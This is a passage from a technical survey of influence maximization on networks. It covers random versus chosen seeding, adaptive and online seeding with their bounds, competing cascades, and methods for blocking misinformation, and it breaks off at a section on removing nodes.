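Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, tested collective influence's assumption that the best nodes to remove are also the best seeds, and found that it failed on a large set of real networks. Suppose a bridge node has one link to each of two groups of 100 nodes. Within each group all nodes are linked to each other, the groups have no other connection, and each edge transmits with probability 10%. Removing the bridge splits the network in half. As a seed, however, the bridge has only a 10% chance of starting a cascade in each group, so its spread is about 21, while any member of either group has a spread of about 100.

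### A few more random seeds

Random seeding can also achieve nearly the same spread as optimal seeding if the planner uses slightly more seeds. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, illustrate this with a star, in which a hub is linked to a large number n of outer nodes and each edge transmits activation with probability 1/2 in either direction. Seeding the hub activates about n/2 nodes. A random seed is almost certainly an outer node, but it activates the hub half the time, so its expected spread is about n/4. With five random seeds, the hub becomes active with probability 31/32, and the expected spread is about 97% of that from seeding the hub.

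The general argument uses live-edge graphs in which a live edge can carry the cascade in either direction. Each seed then activates its connected component, which is the set of nodes it can reach along live edges. If active nodes pass the cascade on to more than one other node on average, a large random network almost certainly has one giant component, which contains a fixed share of all nodes, and the other components are tiny. Any seed in the giant component activates all of it, so careful selection can add little once one seed is there.

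If the giant component contains 60% of the nodes, there is a 97% chance that at least one of four random seeds is in it. If it contains 10%, a 95% chance requires 29 seeds.

Akbarpour and colleagues compare random seeding with an "omniscient" planner who knows in advance which edges will be live, and so does at least as well as any real planner. They prove that in large random networks above the critical point, random seeding matches this planner if it is given extra seeds, whose number may grow arbitrarily slowly with network size. A fixed number of extra seeds is enough to come within a chosen percentage of the planner's spread. In a simulated network of 1,000 nodes where each active node passed the cascade on to 1.5 others on average, seven random seeds achieved at least 95% of the spread of five omniscient ones. Similar theorems hold for networks with a few very large hubs and for random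 directed networks.

They also ran simulations on real social networks. On a Facebook network of about 4,000 people, with a 5% chance of transmission along each edge, ten random seeds did better than 11 chosen by "diffusion centrality", which estimates how much information from a node would reach others within a set number of rounds. The table shows the numbers of random seeds that came close to or exceeded the spread of centrally placed ones in two models of how news about microfinance and weather insurance spreads through villages.

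| Model and network | Central seeds | People reached | Random seeds | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfinance, India | 5 | 165 | 8 | 159 |
| Microfinance, India | 10 | 175 | 11 | 169 |
| Weather insurance, China | 2 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Weather insurance, China | 5 | 20 | 6 | 19 |

Eleven random seeds were enough to match ten central seeds, but matching two central seeds took four random ones, so knowing the network helps more when the budget is very small. Greedy selection would be harder to match, because centrality rankings waste seeds on overlapping positions.

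### When the network map matters

If active nodes pass the cascade on to fewer than one other node on average, a large random network of the simplest kind has no giant component. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that either a few more random seeds do better than the optimal ones, or even the optimal seeds spread the cascade only a little. But a small spread can still matter to the planner, and the choice of seeds then makes a large relative difference. In a star with 1,000 outer nodes and a probability of 1% per edge, seeding the hub activates 11 nodes on average, including itself, and about ten random seeds are needed to match that.

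Time limits have a similar effect. If a cascade in a star network can run for only one step, seeding the hub is essential, because an outer node has no time to reach other outer nodes through the hub. In the Indian village networks, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match diffusion centrality when the process ended after one or two rounds, and fewer than 7 when it ran for four rounds.

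*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) points out that the theorems give averages over random networks and apply only when cascades reach a sizeable share of the nodes. Random seeding can do much worse on a particular network. Suppose the edges of a star run only from the hub to 1,000 outer nodes, each with probability 1/2. Seeding the hub activates about 500 others. An outer node activates no others, so random seeds add only themselves unless they include the hub, and it takes about 380 of them to match the hub's spread on average.

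Random seeding also fails when nodes need reinforcement from several neighbours, because scattered seeds rarely share a neighbour. In the earlier example with 1,000 copies of *d*, the chance that two random seeds are *b* and *c* is about one in 500,000. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) simulated cascades in which adoption depends on several neighbours. A heuristic based on groups of people who always behave alike achieved around 80% of the optimal spread, compared with about 50% for random seeds. Its advantage was largest at intermediate thresholds, because at very high thresholds even the best few seeds produced little spread.

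Whether seeds should be neighbours depends on how the network's links are arranged. In simulations in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024), seeding a person and some of their neighbours worked better than seeding at random on clustered networks when a single exposure rarely led to adoption. On randomly linked networks, random seeding did slightly better.

Choosing the people with the most contacts does not reliably solve the problem either. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, argue that this strategy becomes less effective as ties concentrate around a few hubs, especially when adoption requires a lot of reinforcement. The hubs' followers then have few links to one another, so they cannot give others the repeated exposure needed to spread the behaviour further. Their evidence includes simulations and data from a field trial in Honduras. But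 Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, found that central seeds can help among farmers in Malawi, many of whom needed to learn from several people.

### Attacking or defending without a map

A defender who hides the network map gains little protection if the cascade spreads easily, edges work in both directions and the attacker can add a few extra seeds. Hiding the map is more useful if each seed is hard to obtain or likely to expose the attacker, if the cascade has little time to spread, or if a node needs several active neighbors before it activates. It also protects one-way networks in which a few nodes can reach many others but are hard to reach themselves.

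An attacker may not need to know the whole network to choose good seeds. The strategy in *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) samples some nodes at random, picks one random neighbour of each, and seeds the neighbours with the highest degrees. In simulations, this mostly did better than seeding random neighbours, clustered nodes or the highest-degree nodes in the original sample. It works because well-connected nodes are neighbours of many others. In a large star with links in both directions, for example, a random node is almost always an outer node, and its only neighbour is the hub. Defenders who want to conceal the hubs must therefore also hide the contact lists of ordinary nodes.

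Lowering the probability that edges transmit the cascade makes it more useful to keep the network's structure secret. If enough edges become unreliable, the giant component disappears, and an attacker who doesn't know that structure can no longer rely on a few random seeds to start a large cascade.

Defenders usually need to know the network's structure more than attackers do. Akbarpour and colleagues consider a star in which a random outer node is infected and each edge transmits the infection with probability 1/2. Protecting the hub stops the cascade. Protecting a small share of the nodes at random will probably miss the hub, so the cascade still reaches about a quarter of the network on average. They conjecture that in some networks, to match the best choice of nodes, random protection would have to cover extra nodes amounting to a fixed fraction of the whole network. Keeping the network's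 structure secret could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

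## Choosing seeds while the cascade is being observed

All the methods so far choose the whole seed set before the cascade starts. A planner who can watch the spread may do better by saving some seeds for later. In adaptive seeding, the planner knows the edge probabilities, places one seed at a time and sees some of its effect before choosing the next. In online seeding, the planner knows the network but not the probabilities, and learns them over many separate campaigns.

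### How much the planner sees

Full-adoption feedback shows the entire cascade that a seed causes, including which attempts failed. Myopic feedback shows only which of its neighbours the seed activated.

In the running example under IC with two seeds, the best first seed is *a*, and a planner without feedback adds *f*, for a spread of 4.046875. With full-adoption feedback, the planner waits for the cascade from *a* to stop. Half the time, *d* is still inactive and so is at least one of *b* and *c*. Seeding that inactive neighbour of *a* then adds 1.75 nodes on average, while *f* would add 1.5. Otherwise, *f* remains a best choice. The average spread rises to 4.171875, about 3% more than without feedback. With myopic feedback, switching from *f* helps only when both *b* and *c* are inactive, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average spread is 4.109375.

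### Diminishing returns after each observation

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended diminishing returns to planners who observe as they go. Let Δ(v | ψ) be the expected number of nodes that seeding v would add, given the observations ψ. The objective is adaptive submodular if

Δ(v | ψ) ≥ Δ(v | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ.

Ordinary submodularity concerns gains averaged over all possible cascades. This condition must hold for every set of observations the planner could make.

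It does hold for IC with full-adoption feedback. Once a cascade has stopped, the planner has seen the outcome of every edge that leaves an active node, and of no other edge. The gain from a new seed is therefore its ordinary spread in the network without the active nodes. Further seeds activate more nodes and so shrink this network, which cannot increase that spread.

Adaptive greedy always picks the node with the largest gain given the observations so far. The proof of the ordinary greedy guarantee still works when the best k-seed policy replaces the best seed set, because nothing that policy observes can raise any node's gain. Adaptive greedy therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of that policy's result with k seeds, and at least 86% with 2k seeds.

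The condition fails under myopic feedback. Suppose the planner seeds *a* and sees that *b* is active and *c* is not. Node *d* is then active with probability 1/2, so seeding it would add 0.75 nodes on average. If the planner now seeds *b*, which is already active, nothing spreads further, but the planner learns whether *b* activated *d*. If it did not, the expected gain from seeding *d* doubles to 1.5. Golovin and Krause first claimed that myopic feedback satisfied their condition, then retracted the claim with a similar three-node example. They conjectured that the greedy policy would still guarantee some constant fraction of the optimum.

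*Adaptive Greedy versus Non-adaptive Greedy for Influence Maximization* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2019) points out that LT fails the condition even with full-adoption feedback. In the running example under LT, *c* has a spread of 1.75 as the first seed. If the planner seeds *b* first and *d* stays inactive, seeding *c* is then certain to activate *d*, so the gain from *c* rises to 2.5.

Salha, Tziortziotis and Vazirgiannis (2017), in *Adaptive Submodular Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback*, recover the 1 − 1/e guarantee for a modified problem. In their version of IC, seeds have repeated chances to activate their neighbours, and the objective counts active nodes at every time step rather than only at the end.

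### What feedback is worth

The adaptivity gap is the largest possible ratio, over all networks and budgets, between the spread of the best adaptive policy and the spread of the best fixed seed set. The ratio is only 1.03 in the running example, but it can be much larger.

Suppose 100 celebrities each have a million followers who copy them. The planner can seed only the celebrities' acquaintances, up to 10,000 in total, and each acquaintance has a 1% chance of persuading one particular celebrity. Without feedback, the best plan is to seed 100 acquaintances per celebrity, which persuades about 63 celebrities on average. A planner who sees each result can move on to the next celebrity as soon as one agrees, which raises the average to about 96. In larger versions of this example, the ratio of the average with feedback to the average without it approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

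Peng and Chen (2019), in *Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback*, prove that the gap is at least this large in the standard problem, where any node can be a seed. They also prove that it is at most 4 under IC with myopic feedback, which confirmed Golovin and Krause's conjecture. Their proof treats an adaptive policy as a decision tree in which each path ends in a seed set. A planner can pick one of these sets at random, with the same probability that the policy would end there, and seed it without looking at any feedback. This achieves at least a quarter of the policy's spread.

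*Improved Approximation Factor for Adaptive Influence Maximization via Simple Greedy Strategies* (D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci, 2020) lowered the bound to 2e/(e − 1), about 3.16. The proof compares greedy directly with the best adaptive policy, using an imaginary process in which every seed gets two chances to activate its neighbours. The planner's observations of the first chance give no information about the second, and this restores enough of the diminishing returns for the proof to work.

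The best general upper bound for full-adoption feedback is much weaker. *Better Bounds on the Adaptivity Gap of Influence Maximization under Full-adoption Feedback* (D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci, 2023) proves that the gap is at most the cube root of n, rounded up. The table gives the bounds for IC on general networks, leaving out small estimation errors.

| | Full-adoption feedback | Myopic feedback |
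|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity gap, lower bound | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Adaptivity gap, upper bound | n^(1/3), rounded up | 3.16 |
| Adaptive greedy, share of best adaptive policy | at least 63% | at least 39% |
| Ordinary greedy, share of best adaptive policy | at least a constant times 1/n^(1/3) | at least 32% |

For a million nodes, the upper bound on the adaptivity gap under full-adoption feedback is 100, while the worst known examples reach only 1.58. The true worst-case gap may be much closer to 1.58, since the gap is small on every simple class of network that researchers have analysed. Chen and Peng (2019), in *On Adaptivity Gaps of Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model*, show that it is at most 2 on trees whose edges all point away from the root. D'Angelo and colleagues show that it is at most 2.31 on trees whose edges point towards the root. They also prove a bound of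 √β + 1/(1 − γ) for networks in which all but β nodes activate at most γ neighbours each on average, with γ below 1. With β = 100 and γ = 1/2, the bound is 12 for a network of any size.

### When feedback misleads greedy

The best adaptive policy never does worse than the best fixed seed set, because it can always ignore its observations. Adaptive greedy, however, can do worse than ordinary greedy. Chen and colleagues show that its spread can fall to 1 − 1/e of ordinary greedy's, but no lower, under both IC and LT and with either kind of feedback.

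For example, a planner who has placed one very influential seed must choose two more from three candidates, which are certain to activate 50, 44 and 45 other nodes respectively. Of the third candidate's 45 nodes, the first would also activate 22 and the second would activate the other 23. There is also a 25% chance that the influential seed has already activated ten of the first candidate's nodes, none of which the third would activate.

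Ordinary greedy picks the first candidate, whose expected gain is 47.5, and then the second, for an average total gain of 91.5. Adaptive greedy does the same unless the ten nodes are observed to be active. In that case, the first candidate would add only 40, so adaptive greedy picks the third, which overlaps with both of the others. The best remaining candidate then adds only 21, for a total of 66, whereas the original pair would have added 84. Adaptive greedy's average gain is therefore only 87.

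Chen and colleagues also describe a more cautious version of adaptive greedy that never does worse than ordinary greedy. They prove that, with full-adoption feedback, adaptive greedy can beat ordinary greedy by an arbitrarily large factor in some triggering models, where the edges into a node may be correlated.

Waiting for each cascade to finish can also be slow, and mistakes in the observations can lead to poor choices. One compromise is to place seeds in batches and observe only between batches. For this approach under full-adoption feedback, D'Angelo and colleagues quote a guarantee of about 53% of the best adaptive policy's performance with batches of two, and more than 46% with batches of any size.

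### Learning the probabilities over many campaigns

An online seeder runs T campaigns on the same network. Each campaign starts with every node inactive, uses k seeds and draws new live edges with the same unknown probabilities. The seeder has to balance using the seeds that look best so far against trying others that may be better. This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each edge corresponds to a machine, but the seeder can only choose seeds, and the cascade determines which edges are tried.

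The standard method, CUCB (combinatorial upper confidence bound), deliberately overestimates edges it knows little about. Wang and Chen (2017), in *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, describe it as a loop:

1. For each edge, take the share of observed attempts that succeeded and add √(3 ln t / 2N), where t is the number of the current campaign and N is the number of attempts observed on that edge. Cap the result at 1, and use 1 for edges never observed.
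2. Run an ordinary seed-selection algorithm as if these estimates were the true probabilities.
3. Seed the chosen nodes, observe every edge that leaves an active node, and update the counts.

If an edge has worked in 10 of 50 attempts by campaign 100, its estimate is 0.2 + 0.37 = 0.57. If it has worked in 1,000 of 5,000 by campaign 10,000, the estimate is 0.25. These optimistic estimates help because raising edge probabilities never lowers the spread. When seeds look good only because of inflated estimates, using them tests the overestimated edges and lowers their estimates.

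Regret measures the cost of not knowing the probabilities. Even with perfect knowledge, a fast algorithm can guarantee only a fraction α of the optimum, about 63% for greedy, so the usual definition compares the seeder with that fraction:

Regret(T) = T · α · σ(S*) − E[σ(S₁) + … + σ(S_T)],

where Sₜ is the seed set in campaign t. If every seed set that misses the benchmark does so by at least Δ, regret is at most a constant times log T/Δ, with a constant that depends on the network. Chen (2014), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, established this logarithmic growth. Without such a minimum shortfall, the bound grows roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many campaigns cut the average loss per campaign by a factor of about ten.

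The constant in the early bounds could be enormous because it contained 1/p*, where p* is the smallest positive probability, over all seed sets and edges, that seeding the set leads to the edge being observed. In a chain of 20 edges with probability 1/2, a campaign that seeds the first node observes the last edge only about once in 500,000 attempts. Wang and Chen removed this factor by showing that the less likely an edge is to be observed, the less an error in its probability affects the expected spread. In the running example, a cascade from *a* tests *d*→*e* with probability 7/16, so an error of 0.1 in that edge's probability changes σ({*a*}) by only 0.044.

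Sarıtaç and Tekin (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandit with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, prove that regret stops growing if every choice of seeds has some chance of testing every edge. This condition holds when every node can reach every other, but not in the running example, where seeding *f* cannot test *a*→*b*.

### What the seeder has to observe

CUCB needs edge-level feedback, which shows whether each attempt by an active node succeeds. Wen, Kveton and colleagues consider this realistic for social networks that track who reposts whom (*Online Influence Maximization under Independent Cascade Model with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, 2016). Node-level feedback shows only which nodes became active. If *b* and *c* are both active and *d* then becomes active, the seeder cannot tell which of them activated it. Full-bandit feedback, the most limited version, shows only the total number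 of active nodes.

Large networks have too many edges to learn each edge's probability separately. Wen and colleagues therefore assume that each edge has d known features, such as how often two people interact, and that its probability is approximately a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then learns only d weights, and each observed edge improves the estimates for all the others. It raises its estimates to allow for uncertainty, and raises them more for edges whose features differ from those seen so far. However, if the features predict the probabilities poorly, running more campaigns will not remove the error.

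Their regret bound also takes the shape of the network into account, through the quantity

C* = max √(Σ N² · P), with the sum taken over all edges and the maximum over all seed sets of size k.

For a given seed set, P is the probability of observing the edge, and N is the number of non-seed nodes that the cascade could reach along a path through that edge. In a network where all n nodes are linked to one another, C* for a single seed is of order n² if the edges always transmit influence but only n^1.5 if they almost never do, so learning is easier when cascades are small.

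*Model-Independent Online Learning for Influence Maximization* (2017) avoids assuming IC by estimating how likely each node is to activate each other node by any route. Its regret bound grows with the number of nodes n as n^2.5, or as n²d with d-dimensional features. Wang and Chen object that the paper measures regret against a weaker benchmark, because its algorithm optimizes a substitute for the true spread.

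Such bounds are often uninformative for realistic numbers of campaigns. A campaign can lose at most n nodes, so a bound of order n³ log T is informative only when T is well above n², which means more than a trillion campaigns for a network of a million people. *Learning to maximize global influence from local observations* (2021) criticizes earlier work for this and shows that a seeder can learn from local feedback alone in a narrower class of networks.

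### Attackers who probe and defenders who watch

A defender can use the bound for myopic feedback to estimate the most damage an adaptive attacker could do. Ordinary greedy attains at least 31.6% of what any adaptive policy with myopic feedback can achieve under IC. If greedy seeds activate 200 nodes on average in the defender's simulations, an attacker with the same budget who sees only the first step from each seed cannot average more than about 633. If the attacker can follow the whole cascade, the guaranteed limit is far higher in a large network. Hiding how far a cascade has travelled therefore lowers the limit the defender can guarantee, even if it reduces the actual damage only slightly.

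An attacker who doesn't know the probabilities can learn them from harmless test cascades. Regret measures only lost spread, not the risk that a test exposes the attacker. The regret bounds also depend on the probabilities staying the same, which a defender can prevent by changing the network between attempts. Concealing which node passed something on also helps the defender, because the attacker then gets at most node-level feedback.

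An adaptive seeder can wait without penalty in the standard model, which has no deadline, but a defender who waits loses nodes. Suppose a cascade in the running example is equally likely to start at *a* or *f*, and the defender can remove one of *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. A defender who acts before the cascade starts does best by removing *b* or *c*, which saves 0.39 nodes on average. A defender who sees the seed and acts at once can remove *b* if the seed is *a* and *e* if it is *f*, which raises the average saving to 0.64. Waiting one more step reveals which activation attempts succeeded, but by then *b*, *c* or *e* may already be active, and the average saving falls to 0.33.

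## Blocking a cascade by spreading a rival one

A defender who cannot shut down nodes may still be able to spread a rival cascade, such as a correction to a rumour. This approach, called counter-seeding, starts the protective cascade at chosen nodes so that it reaches others before the harmful one does. Much of the theory began in marketing, where several firms compete for the same customers.

A model of two cascades has to specify whether both use the same edge probabilities. People may pass on two similar news stories equally readily, but share a correction less often than the rumour it corrects. The model also needs a tie-breaking rule for when both cascades reach a node in the same step. The rule may always pick the harmful cascade, always pick the protective one, or pick at random. In all the models below, a node that has adopted one cascade never switches to the other.

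If both cascades spread under IC with the same edge probabilities, one live-edge graph describes both. Each active node belongs to the cascade whose seed has the shortest live path to it. The total number of active nodes is the same however ties are broken.

### Firms competing for adopters

Bharathi, Kempe and Salek, and separately Carnes and colleagues, extended the independent cascade model to competing products. Kempe and colleagues explain that in both versions, a firm that chooses its seeds last faces a submodular problem, so it can choose them greedily. Carnes and colleagues used tie-breaking rules that preserve submodularity, while Bharathi and colleagues avoided ties by using continuous activation delays.

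Borodin and colleagues found that most natural extensions of the linear threshold model lose submodularity, including one that gives each firm its own weights and thresholds. For example, suppose a rival is about to cut the only route from a possible seed to a large group of customers. That seed is worth little alone but becomes valuable once the firm has another seed that stops the rival.

When each firm chooses seeds only for its own benefit, the firms together may reach fewer customers than they could by coordinating. The price of anarchy measures this loss. *Complexity of Equilibrium in Diffusion Games on Social Networks* (2014) defines it as the highest possible total number of customers reached divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own seeds.

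Suppose two firms each choose one seed in the running example under IC, with shared probabilities and ties broken by a fair coin. The best pair is *a* and *f*, which reaches 4.05 nodes on average. But if one firm seeds *a*, its rival wins 1.75 nodes on average by seeding *b* and only 1.5 by seeding *f*, because *b* takes nodes that the first firm would have won. In every equilibrium, one firm seeds *a* and the other seeds *b* or *c*, and together they reach 3.44 nodes on average. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two totals, about 1.18.

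Vetta proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in any "valid utility game". *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) lists the three conditions for such a game: the social utility is submodular, each player receives at least what it adds to the social utility, and the players' payoffs sum to no more than the social utility. Bharathi and colleagues showed that their version of IC meets these conditions.

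The factor of 2 comes from adding all the seeds in the best joint plan to those already chosen at an equilibrium. By submodularity, the total rises by at most the sum of what each firm's planned seeds would add to its rivals' current seeds. Each term in this sum is at most what the firm would earn by switching to its planned seeds, which is at most what it earns now, because no firm can gain by switching at an equilibrium. The firms' current earnings sum to no more than the current total, so the best plan's total is at most twice the equilibrium total.

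Goyal and Kearns study a threshold-like model in *Competitive Contagion in Networks* (2011). For example, a node might adopt one of the competing products with probability xʳ, where x is the share of its neighbours that have adopted either. For two firms, the price of anarchy is at most 4 when r is at most 1. Later work by He and Kempe proved a bound of 2 for any number of firms. When r is above 1, adoption depends on reinforcement from several neighbours, and the price of anarchy has no upper limit. The proof uses two separate groups of nodes arranged in layers, one group much larger than the other. If both firms start in the smaller group, neither gains by moving to the larger one alone, because its product would die out across the layers. With r = 2, a firm that fills half of one layer activates only a quarter of the next, then a sixteenth, then 1/256.

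### Saving nodes from a harmful cascade

In influence blocking maximization, the harmful seeds are given, and the defender chooses k protective seeds to save as many nodes as possible. A node is saved if the protective seeds stop the harmful cascade from activating it. The objective does not count how many nodes adopt the protective cascade.

*Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2011) analyses this problem under IC. The protective cascade wins ties but starts r steps late. Finding the best seeds is NP-hard, but the number of nodes saved is submodular if both cascades have the same probability on each edge, or if the protective cascade crosses every edge with certainty. In both cases, a protective cascade that activates a node can follow every route the harmful cascade would have taken from there.

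With shared probabilities, a protective seed v saves a node w, which the harm would otherwise reach, exactly when

distance(v, w) + r ≤ distance(harmful seed, w),

with both distances measured along live edges. In any one live-edge graph, each protective seed therefore saves a fixed set of nodes, and several seeds save the union of their sets. This is the same coverage structure that makes ordinary spread submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies.

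Submodularity can fail if the protective cascade is less contagious than the harmful one. Suppose the harm starts at *a* in the running example and crosses every edge with certainty, while nobody passes the correction on, so that protecting a node has the same effect as removing it. Seeding *b* alone saves only *b*, and seeding *c* alone saves only *c*, because the harm still reaches *d* through the other node. Once *b* is seeded, however, adding *c* saves *c*, *d* and *e*. The counterexample by Budak and colleagues also relies on two routes to the same node.

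### What a delay costs

Suppose both cascades cross each edge of the running example with probability 1/2, and the harm starts at *a* and wins ties. Without a defence, the harm activates 1.65625 nodes besides *a* on average. A protective seed at *d* saves an average of 7/16 + 7/32 = 0.65625 of them, because it protects both *d* and *e*, which the harm can reach only through *d*. Placing the seed at step 0 or step 1 gives the same result, because the harm needs two steps to reach *d*. Step 2 is too late, because by then the harm has either just activated *d* or never will.

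The table shows how many nodes a single protective seed saves on average if the defender knows where the harm began but not how far it has spread.

| Protective seed | Placed at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* or *c* | 0.96875 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 0.65625 | 0.65625 | 0 | 0 |
| *e* | 0.21875 | 0.21875 | 0.21875 | 0 |

If the defender acts at once, the best seed is *b* or *c*. This saves more than the 0.78 nodes saved by removing *b*, because the protective cascade from *b* may reach *d* before the harm arrives through *c*. If the defender waits one step, the best seed is *d*, and after two steps it is *e*. If the protective cascade won ties, the defender would have one more step to act in every row.

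Budak and colleagues simulated delays in starting the protective cascade on four regional Facebook networks, including one for Santa Barbara in 2008 with 12,814 people and 184,482 links. When the delay was 20% of the harmful cascade's duration and the protective cascade crossed every edge, a single seed saved 90–95% of the people the harmful cascade would otherwise have reached. When both cascades had the same edge probabilities, ten seeds saved 72% on average. The savings fell rapidly as the delay grew, and every method did badly at 70%. The defence was also less effective when the harmful cascade started from someone with at least 40 contacts.

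The choice of method mattered less than the delay before the rival cascade started. In almost all cases, a simple heuristic performed nearly as well as the greedy algorithm. It seeds the people who would infect the most others, leaving out those the harmful cascade has probably already reached. Seeding the people with the most contacts worked well after short delays but not after long ones, when the harmful cascade had often already reached them.

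### Blocking under linear threshold

*Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (He, Song and colleagues, 2011) gives each cascade its own weights and thresholds and lets the harmful cascade win ties. Borodin and colleagues had shown that the number of adopters a cascade wins is not submodular in the same model with a different tie rule. He, Song and colleagues argue that the number of nodes saved from the harmful cascade is submodular. In the live-edge form of LT, each node keeps at most one incoming edge per cascade, so the harmful cascade has at most one path to any node. Saving one node on that path also saves every later node on it, so saving a node never requires blocking two routes at once.

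However, the proof assumes that the protective cascade takes every node to which it has a shorter path than the harm. This can be false, because the harm may take a node on that shorter path and block it. Suppose the harm starts at h and can travel only along h→r→t and h→s₁→s₂→s₃→u, while the protective cascade starts at p and can travel only along p→q→t→u. Each of these edges has weight 1 for its own cascade and 0 for the other.

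A protective seed at p saves no nodes. Its cascade reaches t at the same time as the harmful one and loses the tie, and the harmful cascade later reaches u by the longer route. A protective seed at r saves r and t. Seeds at both p and r save r, t and u, so adding p saves no nodes by itself but saves one more when r is already a seed. The number of nodes saved is therefore not always submodular when the cascades have separate weights, and the usual proof of the greedy guarantee does not apply to this model in general.

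He and colleagues also designed a faster heuristic, CLDAG, which considers only a small, cycle-free network around each node. In their simulations on mobile phone and co-authorship data, it saved about as many nodes as the greedy algorithm and was about 100 times faster. The greedy algorithm took more than eight hours on a network of 6,400 nodes, and a real rumour might spread widely in that time.

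### Sampling the nodes at risk

Reverse sampling also works for blocking when both cascades spread with the same probabilities. Each backward search stops when it reaches a harmful seed, and any node found before then could have protected the starting node. But if the harmful cascade reaches only a small part of the network, most searches start from nodes it would not have reached anyway.

Tong and Du (2019), in *Beyond Uniform Reverse Sampling*, therefore simulate the harmful cascade first and search backwards only from the nodes it reaches, using the same coin flips. Suppose only *a*→*b*, *b*→*d* and *c*→*d* are live in the running example. The harm from *a* reaches *b* and *d*. The backward search from *b* gives the set {*b*}, and the one from *d* gives {*b*, *c*, *d*}. Node *b* is in both sets, so seeding it would save both *b* and *d*. Averaged over many simulations, the number of sets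 containing a protective seed equals the expected number of nodes the seeds save. The resulting algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum.

Some defenders have a deadline, such as an election. In *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2025) count only the nodes saved by then. They prove that this number is submodular when the two cascades share the same probabilities. The result holds whether ties go to the harmful cascade, go to the protective one or are settled by a fixed order of priority. They also tested a sampling algorithm against 100 harmful seeds with a deadline of three steps. It saved nearly as many nodes as the greedy algorithm and was at least 1,000 times faster. The greedy algorithm was too slow to test on their largest network, which had 400,727 nodes.

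Choosing protective seeds jointly may work better than adding them one by one. A program in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) gives every node a probability of being a seed and calculates how changing each probability would affect the rumour's size. It then adjusts all the probabilities together, gradually pushing them towards 0 or 1. With 30 protective seeds on the network Gnutella24, the rumour reached 1,113.6 nodes, about 3% fewer than with the strongest competing method.

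### Slow corrections and crowded networks

Corrections often travel more slowly than rumours. *Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (Simpson, Hashemi and Lakshmanan, 2022) models this by having the rumour cross a live edge in one step, while the truth may need several attempts to cross it. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, a protective seed placed at *b* at step 0 saves 0.875 nodes in the running example instead of 0.96875, because the truth often reaches *d* too late.

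The model also gives people time to react before they decide what to believe, so a correction can work even if it arrives slightly after the rumour. The defender scores two points for each person whom the truth reaches well before the rumour, or whom the defence keeps the rumour from reaching. The defender scores one point for each person who hears both within the reaction time, and nothing for a later correction. This objective is not submodular, even if both cascades are equally likely to persuade people, so Simpson and colleagues use sandwich approximation.

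Adding a protective cascade can help the harmful one spread if another protective cascade is already spreading. In *On Misinformation Containment in Online Social Networks*, Tong, Wu and Du (2018) let people differ in how they rank the sources of messages that arrive at the same time. An existing correction might reach one person and then a second, who trusts it more than the rumour. If a new correction reaches the first person instead, and the second trusts it less than the rumour, the second person adopts the rumour. In one of their examples, adding a protective seed reduces the number of people who escape the rumour from five to four. This cannot happen if all corrections win ties against the rumour or all lose them, because it then makes no difference which correction a person passes on.

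### Choosing whom to warn in advance

Prebunking warns people about false claims or manipulation techniques before they encounter them. In *Network Prebunking Problem*, Furutani, Shibahara and colleagues (2025) ask which k people a defender should warn. In their model, a person v who receives misinformation believes and shares it with probability qᵥ, and otherwise shares a correction. Anyone who receives a correction before the misinformation, or at the same time, believes the correction. Prebunking reduces qᵥ to (1 − εᵥ)qᵥ, where εᵥ is the warning's effect on v. It changes how many people share the misinformation, but not the total number who share either version.

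Suppose everyone in the running example would believe the rumour from *a*, but warning one person halves that person's probability of believing it. Warning *b* prevents an average of 0.44 people from sharing the rumour, while warning *d* prevents 0.33. Person *b* may both reject the rumour and send a correction to *d*.

Finding the best people to warn is NP-hard, but the expected number who share the correction is submodular. The proof fixes the live edges and draws a random number for each person that determines whether a warning would change their mind. If it would, the warning also protects everyone who has a shortest live path from the source through that person. Greedy selection therefore has its usual guarantee, but it needs very many simulations because each warning has a small effect. Furutani and colleagues propose a faster heuristic that considers only the most likely paths around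 each person.

The experiments used two networks built from records of who shared news on Twitter, with 30,813 and 75,915 nodes. Each method warned up to 200 people, with an average effect of 50%, and was simulated 1,000 times. Warning people at random achieved almost nothing, and warning the most susceptible or best-connected people helped only a little. The new heuristic, which tended to choose people who were both susceptible and likely to receive the rumour, reduced misinformation the most on both networks. It worked almost as well when it used only the average effect of a warning instead of the effect on each person, but large errors in estimated susceptibility made it less effective.

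The susceptibility values were rough estimates. Most people in the data had shared only one news item, and the formula gave them a value of 2/3 if that item was false and 1/3 if it was true. The model also leaves out people who reject a correction because it conflicts with their politics, so it may overstate how far one person's warning protects others.

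## Blocking a cascade by removing or hardening nodes and edges

Counter-seeding needs a protective message that can spread by itself. Against a computer worm or a fault in a power grid, a defender usually has to remove nodes or edges, or make nodes harder to activate. In the standard problem the harmful seeds S are known, and the defender removes up to k other nodes, or k edges, before the cascade starts. The aim is to make the number of nodes saved as large as possible:

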